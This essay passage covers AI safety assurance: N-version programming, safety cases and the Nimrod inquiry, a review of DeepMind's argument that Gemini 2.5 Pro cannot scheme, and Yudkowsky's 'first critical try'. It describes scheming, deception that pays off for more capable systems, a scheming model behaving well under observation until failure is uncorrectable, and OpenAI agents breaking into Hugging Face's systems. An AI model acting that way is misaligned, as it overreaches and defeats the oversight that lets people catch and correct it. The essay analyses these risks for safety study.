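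They limited this conclusion to the problem in their experiment. Downer notes that, in experiments, different versions still make systems safer than identical copies would.

Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). A company can now ask an AI model for 27 versions of a program in an afternoon. But versions written by one model may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people. The same concern applies when a company uses one AI model to monitor another with similar training.

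### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Regulators and managers need some way to reach a decision from such incomplete evidence. Many industries use a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965.

In a safety case for a syringe pump, the main claim might be that the pump will not give patients on a certain ward a dangerous dose. The proof about the pump's code could be part of the argument. The hospital would also need evidence about the width of the syringe and the strength of the drug, which the proof does not establish. A safety case therefore shows what a proof contributes and which assumptions need other kinds of support.

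A safety case can also create false confidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe, and that a safety case completed the year before the accident should have identified this danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

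The Nimrod had the long service and stable basic design that Downer considers important, but few people had investigated its warning signs. In 2004, for example, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Years without a disaster make an aircraft safer only if engineers use that time to find and correct faults.

Leveson has criticised safety cases more generally, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe, which is close to how Christiano tested proposals for aligning AI.

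### Safety cases for frontier AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies. One obstacle is that nobody can yet reliably quantify many of the risks. As Dobbe notes, the International AI Safety Report found that even the best methods for managing AI risks often lack the quantitative estimates and guarantees available in other safety-critical fields.

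*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start a design, and revise it until they retire the system. They list hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable and change the design accordingly. Much of the work on AI starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

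In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. This would partly answer the criticism, because the company could still change or stop the training if the safety case failed. But the company would have to argue about abilities the model does not have yet, and test results are a weaker guide to those.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worries that writing safety cases harms people's thinking, and would rather developers focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to gather evidence about risks throughout development. But the Nimrod's safety case was also supposed to do this, so a company can adopt the right method and still use it badly.

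External reviewers can help. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people examined Google DeepMind's published argument about its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, each working about a day a week for three months. The argument concerns *scheming*, in which an AI model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, it runs as follows:

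1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation well enough.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

If the first two statements are true, the third follows, and a machine could check that step. The reviewers mainly doubted the first statement. DeepMind supported it partly by claiming that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm. The reviewers offered two counterexamples in which nobody needed to be stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a mistake at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

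The CrowdStrike example is strong because it shows how much damage a single accepted change can do before anyone intervenes. The Knight Capital example is weaker. DeepMind's paper had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold of $1 billion for financial losses, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both events show that ordinary oversight can miss a harmful change, but because they were accidents, they don't show how often an AI model could make one on purpose.

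The reviewers also found gaps in what the argument covered. DeepMind said that it applied to use inside the company, but not whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind also did not explain what new behaviour would invalidate the argument, even though developers are working to improve some of the abilities the model is supposed to lack. The reviewers still praised the argument as unusually explicit, and they could find these problems only because DeepMind had published it. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on the model's release.

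### What Hendrycks and Woodside recommend

Given the limits of proof, Hendrycks and Woodside mainly recommend improving the many factors that make failures more or less likely, starting with safety culture, which Leveson considers the most important one to fix. The signs of a good culture that they list come largely from research on high-reliability organisations. People in such a culture keep thinking about how things could fail, resist simple explanations, watch closely for unexpected behaviour and adapt quickly. Information can also reach whoever needs it without passing through a fixed chain of command.

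They expect the factors behind a good outcome to multiply rather than add. For example, a good outcome might require that researchers find a workable safety method, that the leading company adopt it, and that its competitors adopt it too. If the first two each have a probability of 50%, the third has a probability of 10%, and all three are independent, the chance of a good outcome is 2.5%. Raising the first probability to 60% increases that chance to only 3%, but raising the third to 20% doubles it to 5%. A field that worked only on technical methods would miss the larger gain from making competitors more likely to adopt them.

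Hendrycks and Woodside also want researchers to pursue many different approaches. If ten independent projects each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. As with layered defences, the benefit is smaller if the projects can all fail for the same reason. Suppose all ten depend on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true, and each has an independent 20% chance of success if the assumption is true. Each project still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 45%. So the projects should differ in what they assume about AI, as well as in their methods.

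Their last recommendation is to make today's simpler AI systems safe and then scale them up carefully, because complex systems that work have usually developed from simpler ones that worked. They acknowledge that a safe system may not stay safe as it grows, since larger systems can behave differently from smaller ones. For example, deceiving people may be a poor strategy for a weak AI system but a good one for a more capable system.

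The evidence for these recommendations is indirect. Hendrycks and Woodside admit that nobody has the time or ability to run controlled trials of what reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, so they rely on factors that have helped with other dangerous technologies. One reader objected that a company with a strong safety culture could lose to competitors that spend more on making their systems powerful. Airlines and aircraft makers also compete, but they all answer to regulators, and a crash can keep customers away from the whole industry. AI companies have less reason to expect their competitors to limit spending on power for the sake of safety.

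### When the first failure could be the last

Even after an air crash that kills hundreds of people, investigators can study the wreckage and engineers can correct the fault. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this would not be possible with an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, because no one would survive to correct the fault. People would have to align such a system correctly on the "first critical try". They could experiment with weaker systems beforehand, but he expected some problems to appear only in systems powerful enough to be dangerous. He thought people could probably solve the problem if they had decades and unlimited attempts.

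This is a serious objection to relying on aviation's method, but it does not show that only proof will do. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have accepted much less than provable alignment or certainty, but he doubted that anyone had a method that met even that lower standard. A proof would also have to work on the first try, and its specification and model could contain mistakes that only use would reveal.

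People therefore need a reliable way to reason from systems they have tested to one they have not. Some researchers argue that this takes mathematical theory, as sending a spacecraft to Mars does. Others reply that the reasoning need not take the form of theorems, since programmers regularly write working new code without proving anything about it. On this view, people who try to prove things about a complicated environment usually have to either prove nothing or rely on unrealistic assumptions. In an example from one such debate, an engineer's proof that a bridge was safe might have left out the effect of something pushing it in time with its natural swing, if no one had yet seen a bridge collapse that way.

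A supporter of theory answered that a proof can cover a danger nobody has thought of, if its assumptions are broad enough. For example, a bridge can be modelled as a weight on a spring with a little friction. Suppose a steady push of a certain strength moves the bridge by 1 millimetre, and the friction is 1% of the amount that would stop it swinging at all. A smooth push of the same strength that rises and falls in time with the bridge builds up a swing of 50 millimetres. Mathematicians can prove that no pattern of pushes up to that strength, whatever its timing, will move the bridge from rest by more than about 64 millimetres. An engineer who designed the bridge to withstand 64 millimetres of movement would protect it from this build-up without having heard of the effect.

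But the engineer would still need to know how strong the pushes could be and how much friction the bridge has. Engineers can measure both. Nobody knows which quantities would play the same role for an AI system that acts in the whole world, so the example is a better reason to look for such a theory than to expect one soon.

A perfect method is no help if it arrives too late. One researcher imagined having to say whether 21 tosses of a fair coin will give more heads or more tails. One machine would report each toss with a 1% chance of error, which gives the right answer about 97% of the time. Another would make no errors, but there is only a 50% chance of building it in time. Relying on it, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75% of the time. The example favours methods that are available and fairly good, but it assumes that people know the error rate and that the errors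 are independent.

The other main reply to Yudkowsky is that smaller failures will give warning. Hendrycks and Woodside write that failures are inevitable but catastrophes are not. The value of these warnings depends on how many small failures people can study before a large one. Suppose people must learn from 50 failures to remove the main dangers. If each failure has a 1% chance of being a catastrophe that ends the process, the chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the chance of getting through all 50 is about 95%. Keeping early failures small therefore matters a great deal, which is a reason to test AI systems in isolation and release them gradually.

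One warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. But people can get used to warnings. The New Atlantis' *If the Reagan Airport crash was “waiting to happen,” why didn’t anyone stop it?* describes how an organisation may first call something dangerous, then abnormal but not proven to be dangerous, and finally normal, because nothing terrible has happened yet. It adds that large bureaucracies find it especially hard to raise concerns that could cast doubt on their reason for existing. An AI company may have similar trouble with evidence that its main product is unsafe.

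An AI system that schemes would be even harder to learn from. If it expects people to correct it after a small failure, it has a reason to behave well until it can cause a failure they can't correct. Until then, its record could look just like that of a safe system. Air crash investigators don't have this problem, because cracks in a fuselage develop the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it.
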